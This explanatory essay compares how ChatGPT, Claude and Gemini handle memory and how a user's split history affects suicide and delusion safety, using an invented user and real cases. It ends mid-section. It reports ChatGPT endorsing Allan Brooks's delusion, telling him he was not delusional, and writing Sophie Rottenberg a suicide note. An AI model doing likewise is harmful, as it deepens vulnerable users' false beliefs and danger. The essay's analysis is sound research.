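# Safety when a person's history is split across several AI assistants

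## How assistants remember people and how a history comes to be split

AI assistants are general chatbots and companion apps built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Character.AI. People ask them for help with spreadsheets and homework, and also talk to them about debts, illnesses, quarrels and sometimes thoughts of suicide. An assistant's provider, the company that runs it, stores these conversations on its own systems. Someone who uses several assistants, or one assistant through several accounts or closed-off chats, has a split history, meaning that no assistant has all of their conversations.

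A split history affects safety because signs of danger can be spread across assistants. A hopeless remark to one and a question about medication to another may each look ordinary. Proposals for addressing this fall into four groups. The first would let several assistants read the same record of a person, called a shared history. The second would keep the records separate to protect privacy. The third relies on portability, a user's ability to take data from one provider and use it with another. The fourth would have companies share only a warning that someone may be at risk, without the conversations behind it. All four depend on what information an assistant already has when someone writes to it.

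### What reaches the model when a message arrives

A language model retains nothing from one reply to the next. It computes each reply from what it learned in training and from the text, called the context, that the provider's software supplies. In AI assistants, "memory" means putting some older text back into the context.

Colin, an invented 43-year-old bookkeeper who has recently separated, asks ChatGPT for help with a letter to his landlord. The software gives the model OpenAI's own rules, any custom instructions Colin has written about the kind of answers he likes, and as much of the current chat as length allows. It may then look for older material. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, this can include past chats, saved memories, files in the user's library and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. The software does this only when older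 context seems likely to improve the answer, and memory does not keep every detail of every conversation. Colin's request might therefore reach the model with a line saying that he rents a one-bedroom flat and prefers short paragraphs.

Another assistant cannot retrieve what Colin told Claude last week. According to the Social Science Research Council's *The Memory Walled Garden* (2025), conversations never pass between Claude and ChatGPT unless the user copies them manually.

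Providers have also differed in how they add older text to the context. In autumn 2025, by the Social Science Research Council's estimate, ChatGPT's software automatically added the user's messages from the last 20 to 40 conversations to each new chat, whereas Claude's model had to call a search tool to retrieve anything. This makes a large difference to whether an assistant can connect an old remark with a new one. Automatic insertion puts the old remark in the context, but a search happens only if something in the new message prompts it, and a letter to a landlord probably wouldn't.

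Both designs have changed since. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes that the model saved during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. A year later OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that writes notes from many past conversations without anyone asking. In June 2026 it rebuilt the whole system on that process and released it first to paying users in the United States. Thurrott (2026), a technology news site, covered the release under the name Dreaming V3. The new version revises its notes as time passes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the example of a note that someone is going to Singapore in July, which becomes a note that they went once the trip is over. Users can read and correct a summary of the stored notes, but the summary omits some of them.

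OpenAI judges memory by whether it carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and stays up to date. These aims are sensible for OpenAI's examples, planning holidays and buying camera gear, but they don't settle whether a bleak remark from January is still in the notes by June. A process that keeps what looks most useful could plausibly keep the remark or drop it.

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude's memory now saves separate topics during a chat, whereas the older version wrote a single summary every 24 hours. Users on paid plans can also have the model search their past chats. The memory leaves out health, religion, politics and similar matters unless the user switches them on. It never stores criminal history or immigration status, even on request. OpenAI, by contrast, warns users that sensitive information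 can appear in ChatGPT's memory if they share it. Suppose Colin tells both assistants that he takes antidepressants. ChatGPT's memory may carry the fact into later chats. On default settings Claude's memory will not, so a later Claude chat will lack the fact unless Colin has a paid plan and the model searches the right conversation.

Gemini can draw on past chats and the user's instructions, and Google lets subscribers who opt in add Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube.

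Providers handle transcripts, memory and safety notes under different rules. A transcript is the full text of a conversation. Memory is the much smaller selection that an assistant stores about a user and brings into later chats. A safety note records earlier signs of danger. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the company's version, the safety summary, as short, temporary and separate from memory. Deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it, and Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude. Turning off ChatGPT's memory does not delete the transcripts or stop the limited safety uses. A provider can therefore hold a great deal about Colin that its assistant never receives when he writes.

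### Five places where a history breaks

An assistant may not carry everything from one chat into the next. In January Colin spends an hour with ChatGPT working out the cost of running two households. Near the end he types that he can't picture himself being around next winter. The transcript stays in his account, but when he returns in March for help with a letter to his landlord, the new chat receives only a selection from the old ones. The rent and the flat are the obvious things to select, and the January sentence may or may not be included. History can also be split between typing and talking. Gemini Live, Google's voice mode, worked without memories of past chats until an update that Android Authority reported, so someone who used both text and voice had two histories in one app.

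**In temporary and project-only modes.** Some nights Colin wants to write about how tired he is of everything without leaving a record, so he opens a temporary chat. He keeps his divorce papers in a project (a folder of chats and files) set to project-only memory. These modes differ in which way text can travel. The table draws on the pages already named and on OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* and *Projects in ChatGPT*, and Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*.

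| Kind of chat | Does earlier memory reach it? | Does it feed later memory? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ordinary chat with memory on | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT, temporary, personalised | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT, temporary, unpersonalised | No | No |
| ChatGPT, locked chat | Yes | Not the messages a user sends while the lock is on |
| ChatGPT, project-only memory | Only from the same project | Only within the same project |
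| Claude, incognito | No, though profile preferences still apply | No |
| Claude, chat inside a project | Only the project's own memory | Only the project's own memory |
| Gemini, one chat with Personal Intelligence switched off | No | Yes |

A personalised temporary chat in ChatGPT can use what Colin said before but passes nothing on to later chats. A Gemini chat with personalisation off does nearly the opposite. It starts without his past, but Google may use what he writes in it to personalise another chat, unless he picks Gemini's own temporary mode. According to Google's *Use Gemini Apps*, temporary chats stay out of his recent chats and saved activity. A user could easily misunderstand which way a setting labelled as privacy works.

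OpenAI may keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety reasons, and Anthropic keeps incognito chats for 30 days by default. In rare, high-risk situations, ChatGPT may still use safety-relevant context from earlier conversations, even in a temporary chat with personalisation off. But ordinary memory keeps no record of Colin's bad nights.

**Between accounts.** At work, Colin uses Gemini through one of his firm's Google accounts. In April he asks it to help him write handover notes on all his clients, thorough enough that nobody would need to ring him. His work account is separate from the one on his phone, and Google does not offer Personal Intelligence, the feature that links past chats and connected apps, on work, school or supervised accounts. People can also use some of Gemini's features without signing in, which leaves no account to attach a history to. On Claude's plans for organisations,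 owners can export even incognito chats, so a company might obtain text that would not be available in any of the employee's later chats.

**Between providers.** On a friend's advice, Colin also has Claude on his phone. He asks it whether his sleeping tablets mix with alcohol. Any careful person might ask that, and Claude receives the question without any context. No company has all the pieces of Colin's history here, whereas most of the earlier breaks fall inside one company, which could in principle join the pieces by changing its own software. The history stays split unless Colin carries the text over himself, by pasting it or by using memory import, a feature that loads a summary or transcripts from one assistant into another. This gap has no deep technical cause. The Social Science Research Council argued in 2025 that the companies could open their memory systems to outside apps and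 chose not to. *AI Agents and Memory*, from the Washington think tank New America, describes how the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools, could let memory move between services.

A person's history can be split between assistants and the people in their life. Colin's sister knows that he spent a week in hospital two winters ago after a crisis. His doctor prescribed the tablets. Neither knows about his chats, and he hasn't told any assistant about the hospital stay. Parents can receive safety notifications about a teenager's use of ChatGPT, and OpenAI has announced a trusted-contact feature that lets an adult user name someone to receive notifications when the user may need support. Both features send information from one assistant to a person, so neither would pass what Colin's sister knows to an assistant. The hospital stay might be the most useful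 fact for judging his question about the tablets.

The pieces in this example were invented to fit together and suggest a man in danger. Someone who read all of a real person's fragments would often find a man worn out by a divorce, careful about his tablets and conscientious about his clients. A split history hides some emergencies, but joining the pieces could also produce a warning about someone who is not at risk.

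### How common the split is

About half of US adults use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily, according to a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). One in ten said they use chatbots for emotional support. Among adults under 30, one in five do (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

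It is harder to say how many of these people use more than one assistant, because published figures vary widely. The lowest comes from *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) by Apptopia, a firm that tracks mobile apps. In that report, 86% of American users in the second quarter of 2026 used one chatbot app, 11% used two and 3% used three or more. People counted as users of an app only if they opened it at least five times within a month.

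By contrast, Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 44% of adults ever use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok, 6% Claude and 3% Character.AI. These shares add up to 116%, and only about half of adults use any chatbot, so the average user must use a little over two. Among people 65 and over, the shares add up to 55% and about a quarter use chatbots, which also gives slightly more than two each. Using several chatbots therefore doesn't seem peculiar to the young, though these averages can't show whether most users use two or a minority use five.

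Surveys of enthusiasts find even higher rates of using more than one assistant. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) had complete answers on this point from 170 active users, who had used an average of 2.83 platforms in the previous six months. Of these users, 82.4% had used two or more, 52.9% three or more, and 7.1% six or seven. *LLMartini* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 383 people with a mean age of about 24, and 93% reported using two or more models concurrently.

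Most of the disagreement comes from who was in the sample and what counted as use. Awan and colleagues recruited mainly through Reddit forums about AI and productivity, and four-fifths of their respondents used an assistant daily. They say the sample probably overrepresents power users. Shi and colleagues were designing a tool for people who compare several models, and their respondents were young and heavy users. Apptopia's population is broader, but it counts only phone apps, so it would miss a person who uses ChatGPT on the phone and Copilot in a browser at the office. Apptopia also got a bigger spread when it counted anyone who had opened an app even once.

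Counting only apps opened at least five times a month is reasonable for measuring market share but too strict for safety, because a person may disclose something important in a single conversation in an app they rarely use, and their other assistants can't access it. Pew's "ever use" measure is too loose, because it includes people who once asked Copilot to fix a formula and never told it anything that matters for safety. The share of users whose split history could hide something important is presumably between the figures these two measures give, but that range is wide.

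Apptopia also compared the 30 days before and after people downloaded a second assistant. In three of the four pairings it examined, people kept using the new app and spent more time than before in the old one. The exception was ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude, and even they cut their time in ChatGPT by only 13.5%. Histories become split because people who add an assistant mostly keep using both, so both records keep growing. Figures from the trade publication PYMNTS suggest that some people use two assistants even for the same kind of task. In PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* (2026), 60% of AI users turn to ChatGPT for shopping and 57% to Gemini. If both percentages describe the same group, at least 17% use both for shopping.

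The number of apps people use does not show what they put in each. The closest look at that is *One Is Not Enough*, by Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026) at KAIST, a South Korean university. They asked ten people aged 23 to 29 to log each use of an assistant over four days. The participants made 129 entries, recording which model they used, why, what they asked and how they felt, and then gave interviews of about half an hour.

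Participants divided their use of assistants in three ways. Four had one favourite for both work and private life, and used others for a second opinion or a special task. One of them used ChatGPT for both emotional support and drafting reports because "it already knows what I mean." Another three kept their main assistant for work and felt little need to discuss personal matters with it. One of them said she never used it for personal counselling and thought it would be a waste of time. The last three had separate favourites for work and private life. One of them asked a fast version of Gemini casual questions, including ones about pharmacies, and reserved the strongest model he could get for work.

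Four of the study's ten participants sometimes stayed with a familiar assistant because explaining themselves to another was too much trouble. A wildlife photographer who talked to Gemini about birds said that "Claude would just think I'm a weirdo." If people choose where to confide in the same way, memory may lead them to discuss their private lives mostly with one assistant, and the history that matters most may be less split than it would seem from the number of apps they use. But the participant with the pharmacy questions might ask about tablets in the app that has the least information about him. One participant did paste Claude's answers into ChatGPT to start a debate between them, but this was work material, and nothing in the study suggests that people do the same with conversations about low moods.

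Pyo and colleagues studied only ten people, all chosen because they already used at least two services, so the study cannot show how common any of these patterns is. The participants were mostly graduate students, engineers and designers, and the diary was about coordinating tasks, not distress.

None of these researchers measured what would matter most, which is how often people at risk of suicide, violence or delusion divide what they disclose between assistants. Pew's figure of one in ten counts people who seek emotional support from chatbots, but does not separate those who use one chatbot from those who use several. Measuring this would require either matching records from several providers to the same person or surveying people who have been in crisis about what they told each assistant. The counts also omit splits within a single provider. Someone who appears in Apptopia's data as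 a loyal user of one app could have disclosed part of their history in a temporary chat and the rest through a work account.

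## The case for letting assistants see the whole history

The argument for a shared history rests on four claims. Danger often shows as a pattern over time. Each part of the pattern can look harmless alone. An assistant that has only one part cannot detect the pattern, and one that had all the parts would respond better. If these claims are true, letting ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini read the same record of Colin would make him safer.

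OpenAI made most of this argument about ChatGPT when it introduced safety summaries in May 2026. It wrote that a later conversation "may appear benign" without the context of an earlier one. Applying the argument across several companies is an inference, because the evidence comes from single conversations, single companies, and the work of clinicians, police and social workers.

### Danger that builds up

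Some chatbot users drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin et al., 2026) argues that the risk usually builds up over a long dialogue, with no single tipping point. Even when no message is overtly unsafe, a person can lose sleep, withdraw from other people and think about little except the chatbot. Most safety tests last only one or a few turns, but harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges. Grading only the last reply would miss the exchanges in which the user became certain of a false belief.

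Professional risk assessors also consider signs together. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) describes a British checklist for domestic abuse on which 14 or more "yes" answers would normally send a case to a meeting of several agencies. It also cites a Home Office analysis of domestic homicide reviews. In six of the reviews, practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments together. In some cases the police had assessed only the incident in front of them. An assistant that sees only one conversation is in a similar position, although in the reviews the earlier assessments already existed and nobody had considered them together.

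Part of the pattern may come from the assistant's own replies. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users with conditions such as depression, mania and psychosis in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. The chatbots' replies became more concerning as the conversations went on, most steeply with simulated mania and psychosis. But some conversations went wrong after the first turn, some went wrong and then recovered, and some hardly changed. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) finds that risk factors for psychological harm tend to recur from one reply to the next, based on 6,237 chatbot replies.

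Both studies measured the chatbots' behaviour, not the danger to a real person, and Weilnhammer and colleagues instructed their simulated users to provoke failures. The studies still strengthen the case for sharing in one respect. If one assistant has spent a week agreeing with someone's delusion, a second assistant has no record of that unless the history is shared.

Even an assistant with a complete record of Colin's chats would see only what he chose to type, and some dangers leave little sign there. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) reports that about 50 to 60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour do not tell others about them. Between 11 and 17% of people surveyed after an attempt said they had had neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan beforehand. Morrin adds that clinicians cannot reliably read a mental state from a transcript, and that the patients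 at highest risk sometimes say the least.

### What each sign is worth

Splitting a history matters most when signs are ambiguous. An expert group convened by the American Association of Suicidology, which Peart and colleagues cite, separated acute warning signs from a broader set. The group advised immediate help for a threat of suicide, and contact with a mental health professional for hopelessness, withdrawal or a change in sleep. An assistant doesn't need another company's records before responding to an explicit threat, but it might need them before responding to a remark about bad sleep. People with harmful aims can also divide their requests between systems so that no single request looks alarming.

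A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much could be lost. Suppose 1 in 1,000 users is in acute danger, so the odds are 1 to 999. Colin has given one sign to each of three assistants: the remark about next winter to ChatGPT, the question about tablets to Claude and the handover notes to Gemini. If each sign is ten times as common among people in danger as among everyone else, each multiplies the odds by ten.

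| What an assistant has | Odds of acute danger | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No sign | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| One sign | 10 to 999 | About 1% |
| Three independent signs, each multiplying the odds by 10 | 1,000 to 999 | About 50% |
| Three overlapping signs, multiplying the odds by 10, 2 and 2 | 40 to 999 | About 4% |

If the signs are independent, three assistants each put the danger at about 1%, while one assistant with the whole history would put it at about 50%. This is the strongest form of the case for sharing, and it depends heavily on that independence. Having one sign must not make the others more likely, either among people who are in danger or among people who are not. Colin's signs probably aren't independent, because a divorce can make a man gloomy, keep him awake and lead him to hand over his work for a while without putting him in danger. If the second and third signs mostly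 repeat the first, each might only double the odds, and the assistant with the whole history would put the danger at about 4%.

The same condition applies to medical tests. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* explains that one positive result for a rare disease is very weak evidence, and that repeating the test eventually gives an accurate diagnosis only if the results are independent given the patient's true state.

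Research on suicide suggests that real warning signs overlap a great deal. Corke, Mullin and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models*, pooled 102 models that used clinical judgement or combined two or more risk factors. People whom the models classed as high-risk had 7.7 times the odds of suicide of the lower-risk group, but in the studies that followed groups of people over time, 2.8% of the high-risk group died by suicide. Outside machine learning, models with many factors did no better than models with few, as one would expect if the extra factors mostly repeat the others. Machine-learning models had somewhat higher odds ratios, but the difference could have been due to chance.

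These models mostly used facts such as past attempts and diagnoses, often to predict deaths years later. A person's messages to three assistants in the same month might overlap less. But even a strong, recent sign leaves the probability low when the outcome is rare. Teismann and colleagues describe a study that followed more than 80,000 people for four years. Those who had reported thoughts of death or self-harm almost every day were ten times as likely to die by suicide as those who had reported none, but their risk was still only 0.3%.

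Supporters of sharing can reply that an assistant doesn't need to predict a death before it asks someone how they are. A rise in risk from 1% to 4% would be a decent reason to ask a gentle question, though a poor one to call the police. Similarly, Teismann and colleagues want clinicians to stop sorting patients by predicted risk and find out what caused the crisis, what keeps it going and what the patient needs to feel safer. An earlier conversation could help answer those questions even if it barely changed the predicted risk.

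However, an assistant can learn much of this by asking. Teismann and colleagues recommend, among other methods, inviting the patient to tell the story of the crisis, which usually takes about ten minutes. Colin could tell his story to any of his three assistants if he were willing. A shared history would add most when someone can't face explaining the crisis again or is hiding it.

### From having the signs to acting on them

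The last claim, that an assistant that could see the whole pattern would respond better, is the weakest. Staff in mental health services often have the relevant facts and still judge the risk to be low. Peart and colleagues cite a British inquiry into 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with these services. Staff judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at the final contact, even though many had known risk factors such as self-harm or substance misuse.

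Peart and colleagues also tested whether a model acts on warning signs when it has all of them. They and three mental health support workers from London wrote nine scenarios involving depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In each, a user asks for everyday help, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg, and makes five worrying remarks. In the mildest depression scenario, one of the remarks is "sorry slow, not sleeping well". The remarks came either all together in the 21st message or one at a time, in messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. The researchers compared the model's reply to the 21st message with the reply the support workers would expect, which ranged from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside and dealing with the danger.

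By the 21st message, the model had all five remarks in its context in both versions. GPT-5.5 met the support workers' standard in 59% of conversations when the remarks came together and in 3% when they were spread out. Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick fell from 26–41% to 3–6%. Anthropic's models fell much less, with Claude Sonnet 5 going from 68% to 59% and Claude Opus 5 from 97% to 87%. The support workers' expectations hardly changed, though one of them expected a milder reply to spread-out remarks in one scenario.

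The standard was demanding, and a model could fail it without ignoring the user. When the remarks were spread out, GPT-5.5 still suggested some kind of support in 71% of conversations. The researchers tested the models with reasoning switched off and without the instructions, memory and safety filters that providers add, so the finished products may do better. Still, four of the six models rarely gave the expected reply even with every remark available. Giving such a model transcripts from two more companies would probably not help much.

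How the history is presented seems to matter more. In *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three assistants messages from a user whose suicide risk was rising. According to Peart and colleagues, the assistants intervened appropriately in 41.7% of cases when they received the messages separately, 50.0% when the messages formed one conversation, and 87.5% when a single prompt combined them. Separate messages resemble a split history, and a conversation resembles a shared transcript. The combined prompt is more like a summary, but it also included an instruction to consider all the earlier statements, which may explain part of the gain.

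Longer transcripts may make suicidal thoughts harder for models to detect. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, inserted statements expressing suicidal thoughts into real therapy transcripts at different points, up to 200 turns in. The models flagged these statements less reliably the later they appeared.

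Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, which assesses the risks to teenagers, found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI could recall earlier details but did not work out which ones mattered, a problem it calls "memory without judgment". In one long conversation, ChatGPT gave a tester advice on covering up self-harm scars instead of directing them towards help. Claude was better than the others at connecting signs across messages, but it at first treated symptoms of bulimia as a physical illness.

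Providers can probably improve on this by having a separate system look for danger. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes one that monitors the whole conversation. The system missed few risky conversations and raised few false alarms. OpenAI also reports that ChatGPT replies more safely when it has safety summaries. These results support sharing a short summary of the relevant signs more than giving every assistant Colin's whole history.

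### What sharing could have changed for Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, told the story in *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (The New York Times, 2025). For months Rottenberg had confided in ChatGPT, which she had set up as a therapist called Harry. Around early November she told it she planned to kill herself after Thanksgiving. She also told it she was not being truthful with her human therapist. The television station WKBW reported that she had instructed the chatbot to keep everything private and not to refer her to professionals.

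WKBW also reported that nobody else knew, but Reiley's essay contradicts this. In December Rottenberg told her parents that she was suicidal, but assured them that it would pass and they needn't worry. They didn't learn how much she had hidden until July, when her best friend thought to check the chat logs.

Sharing between assistants would probably have changed little in Rottenberg's case. Her Google searches also pointed to suicide, so a second company had part of the story, but she had already told ChatGPT the most important part in plain words. ChatGPT urged her to contact someone and gave her a crisis line number. It also refused twice to write a suicide note, then wrote one at the third request, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the nearly 1,800-page log for NPR, said the chatbot responded to Rottenberg's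 requests and not necessarily to her state of mind. She said a human therapist would have talked about the suicidal thoughts first.

Telling a person could have changed more. A therapist who knew about the plan could have worked through a safety plan with her or encouraged hospital treatment. Her parents would have had reason to doubt that the crisis was passing. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced its trusted-contact feature. After trained staff review a case, it can send the contact a brief alert that includes none of the conversation. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that a user can switch to an account with no contact set up. Linking a person's accounts would close that gap, at least within one company.

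Reiley writes that nobody can know whether hospital treatment would have saved her daughter. She also suggests that Rottenberg may have kept her worst thoughts from her therapist because she feared being committed, and that talking to a chatbot had fewer consequences. If Rottenberg had known that ChatGPT would alert her therapist, she might not have told it about the plan either.

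## The case for keeping each assistant's history separate

A shared history would include an assistant's mistakes as well as the user's words. If ChatGPT had spent weeks agreeing with a false belief, Gemini would receive that agreement too. People who want to keep histories separate argue that an assistant without the record is better able to disagree. Their best example is the case of Allan Brooks in May 2025, in which a second assistant corrected the first. They also argue that people are entitled to tell different things in different settings, and that no single company should hold everything a person has confided.

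### Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT

Brooks, a corporate recruiter and divorced father of three from outside Toronto, already had his history split between two assistants. His employer gave him Gemini for work, and he used ChatGPT at home for recipes and for advice during his divorce. On 6 May, after watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, he asked ChatGPT to explain the number. He remarked that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional way of describing a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT praised the insight. Within days he had a theory in which numbers change over time, and ChatGPT had named it chronoarithmics.

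The New York Times obtained the whole conversation, and DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* reprints its report. Brooks spent about 300 hours with ChatGPT over 21 days, writing 90,000 words and receiving more than a million. ChatGPT told him that the theory could break the encryption that protects global payments, then drafted warnings for him to send to the US National Security Agency and others. When almost nobody replied, it told him that the findings were too serious for people to answer and that a security agency was probably watching him. He skipped meals, slept little and fell behind at work.

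Brooks asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether any of this was real. On the first night he asked if he sounded delusional, and it replied "not even remotely crazy." Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), from his lawsuit against OpenAI, reproduces the answer he got on 19 May after his brother said he seemed manic. ChatGPT told him he was neither manic nor delusional, and offered to help him write a simpler version of the story for his brother. He put all these questions to the assistant that had helped build the theory. Starting a new chat might not have helped, because ChatGPT's memory feature pulled in context from earlier ones, as Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the Times, pointed out.

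Brooks also asked Gemini, twice. The first time, according to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), Gemini replied that Brooks would be a modern-day Einstein if the theory worked. He took this to ChatGPT, which agreed. By 24 May he had realised that his questions were leading. He opened a new Gemini chat, asked about a hypothetical framework for the knapsack problem, a puzzle about packing the most valuable load into a limited space, and asked how likely such a discovery was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)." For half an hour Brooks pasted each assistant's messages into the other, until ChatGPT admitted that the discovery was false.

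He had already begun to doubt his belief before then, when the authorities he contacted didn't respond, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). Gemini helped him give it up completely.

### A fresh view or a different product?

Gemini may have broken Brooks's delusion on 24 May because it was a different product from ChatGPT, or because it had none of the three-week conversation. A test by the Times reporters helps to separate these explanations. They gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from Brooks's conversation and had each model write the next reply. Wherever the excerpt came from in the conversation, both models responded much as ChatGPT had. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and hadn't eaten that day, both confirmed his supposed breakthroughs and encouraged him to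 eat. The Times concluded that Gemini had broken the delusion because it had no earlier part in the conversation and received the whole fantastic scenario in the first message.

Brooks's earlier question to Gemini complicates that conclusion. In Milton's account, Gemini had only what Brooks told it that time too, and it still flattered him. The difference by 24 May was the wording of the question. The reporters did not try the remaining combination, a neutral question with the old conversation attached. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) suggests this might have partly worked. In that study, a model's internal representation of which claims were true drifted during a conversation about chakras, but much of the drift reversed after an added exchange in which the model criticised its own earlier replies.

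*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger replay, using 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions. The original replies scored 86.2% on a measure of delusional behaviour, such as endorsing the user's delusion. Given the same conversations, GPT-5.4 scored 15.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 64.1%. Part of the drop arises because the researchers looked for conversations with bad replies. When they reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the originals, it scored only 50.3%. That score is a fairer baseline than the original 86.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse.

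The product therefore matters a great deal, and so does the history. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which assistants failed to discourage self-harm in a user with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

One reason may be that a chatbot's replies tend to stay consistent with what it has already written. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model to 390,447 messages from 19 people's chat logs. A delusional message from the user had the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect halved in about half a turn. The effect of the chatbot's own delusional messages took two and a half turns to halve, so it built up. On average, it roughly tripled the odds that the next reply would be delusional. Logs can show only which messages tend to follow which, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment.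 But a tendency to stay consistent would explain why a chatbot with no earlier replies could break the pattern.

A second assistant reading a shared history would see those replies as another system's words and might give them less weight, but it would probably still give them some. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that models also revise their answers to fit claims from outside sources, especially claims that look well supported. ChatGPT's account of chronoarithmics could look well supported because it came with computer code and reports of successful simulations.

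Outside mental health, the evidence that an assistant reviews work better without the earlier conversation is mixed. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in code, documents and scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. A review in a new session scored 28.6% on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were right. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and its difference from the new session's score could have been chance.

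### What an independent opinion is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a shared history could make two assistants more likely to endorse the same false belief. Suppose each assistant endorses a user's false belief 30% of the time. If they judge independently, both endorse it in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases. If the second instead reads the first one's account and agrees with its endorsements 80% of the time, both endorse it in 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of cases. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which the assistants keep separate histories but tend to make the same mistakes.

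| Second assistant | Agrees when the first is wrong | Both endorse the belief | Of 30 people misled by the first, the second corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate and independent | 30% | 9% | 21 |
| Separate, but prone to the same mistakes | 50% | 15% | 15 |
| Has read the first one's account | 80% | 24% | 6 |

The middle row is probably closer to reality than the top one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more overlap in their mistakes, even across companies. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

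Neither study measured how models respond to delusions, so the 50% is a guess. If it were right, separate histories would spare 9 in every 100 people from hearing the same false answer twice, compared with 15 under full independence.

### Different things for different settings

The privacy argument would hold even if assistants never made mistakes. It draws on contextual integrity, a theory Nissenbaum introduced in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). On this view, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (Nissenbaum, 2015) divides such a norm into three parts: the people involved (the person the information is about, the sender and the recipient), the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition on which the information passes. Examples of such conditions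 are "in confidence" and "with a signed waiver".

*Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an information flow that breaks a norm. A hypothetical cancer survivor lives in a country where people can legally leave a past diagnosis off an insurance application. The survivor turns on a chatbot's memory, tells the chatbot about a fear that the cancer will return, and later asks it for help with an insurance questionnaire. The draft answers don't mention cancer, but they mention regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. The insurer's software then rates the survivor as a higher risk.

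Here the subject and the type of information stay the same, but the recipient changes from a chatbot offering comfort to an insurer. The transmission principle changes too, because the survivor spoke in confidence and the law did not require the insurer to know. Every step was lawful, and the survivor had agreed to the memory feature. In Nissenbaum's theory, that agreement doesn't by itself make the sharing appropriate, since control by the individual is only one of many transmission principles.

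All this happened inside one assistant. If assistants shared a history, it could happen in any that reads the record, including one the survivor uses only for forms. Models do not reliably withhold such details. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that they revealed inappropriate details at rates of up to 69% on one test.

However, contextual integrity is not quite an argument for keeping companies' records apart. Nissenbaum treats a context as a part of social life, such as health care, family or work, and rejects the idea that it is a technology platform or a business model. Colin, the invented bookkeeper, wrote to ChatGPT about both his rent and his despair, so separating ChatGPT's records from Claude's would leave those two settings mixed. Separating work from private life inside ChatGPT would follow the theory more closely.

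The theory also allows new flows of information. Nissenbaum would compare a new flow with the old one by asking who gains and loses, whether the result is fair, and whether it serves the purpose of the setting. A flow that got Colin medical help might pass this test, but one that put information about his sleeping tablets into his employer's Gemini account would not.

### Why no company should hold everything

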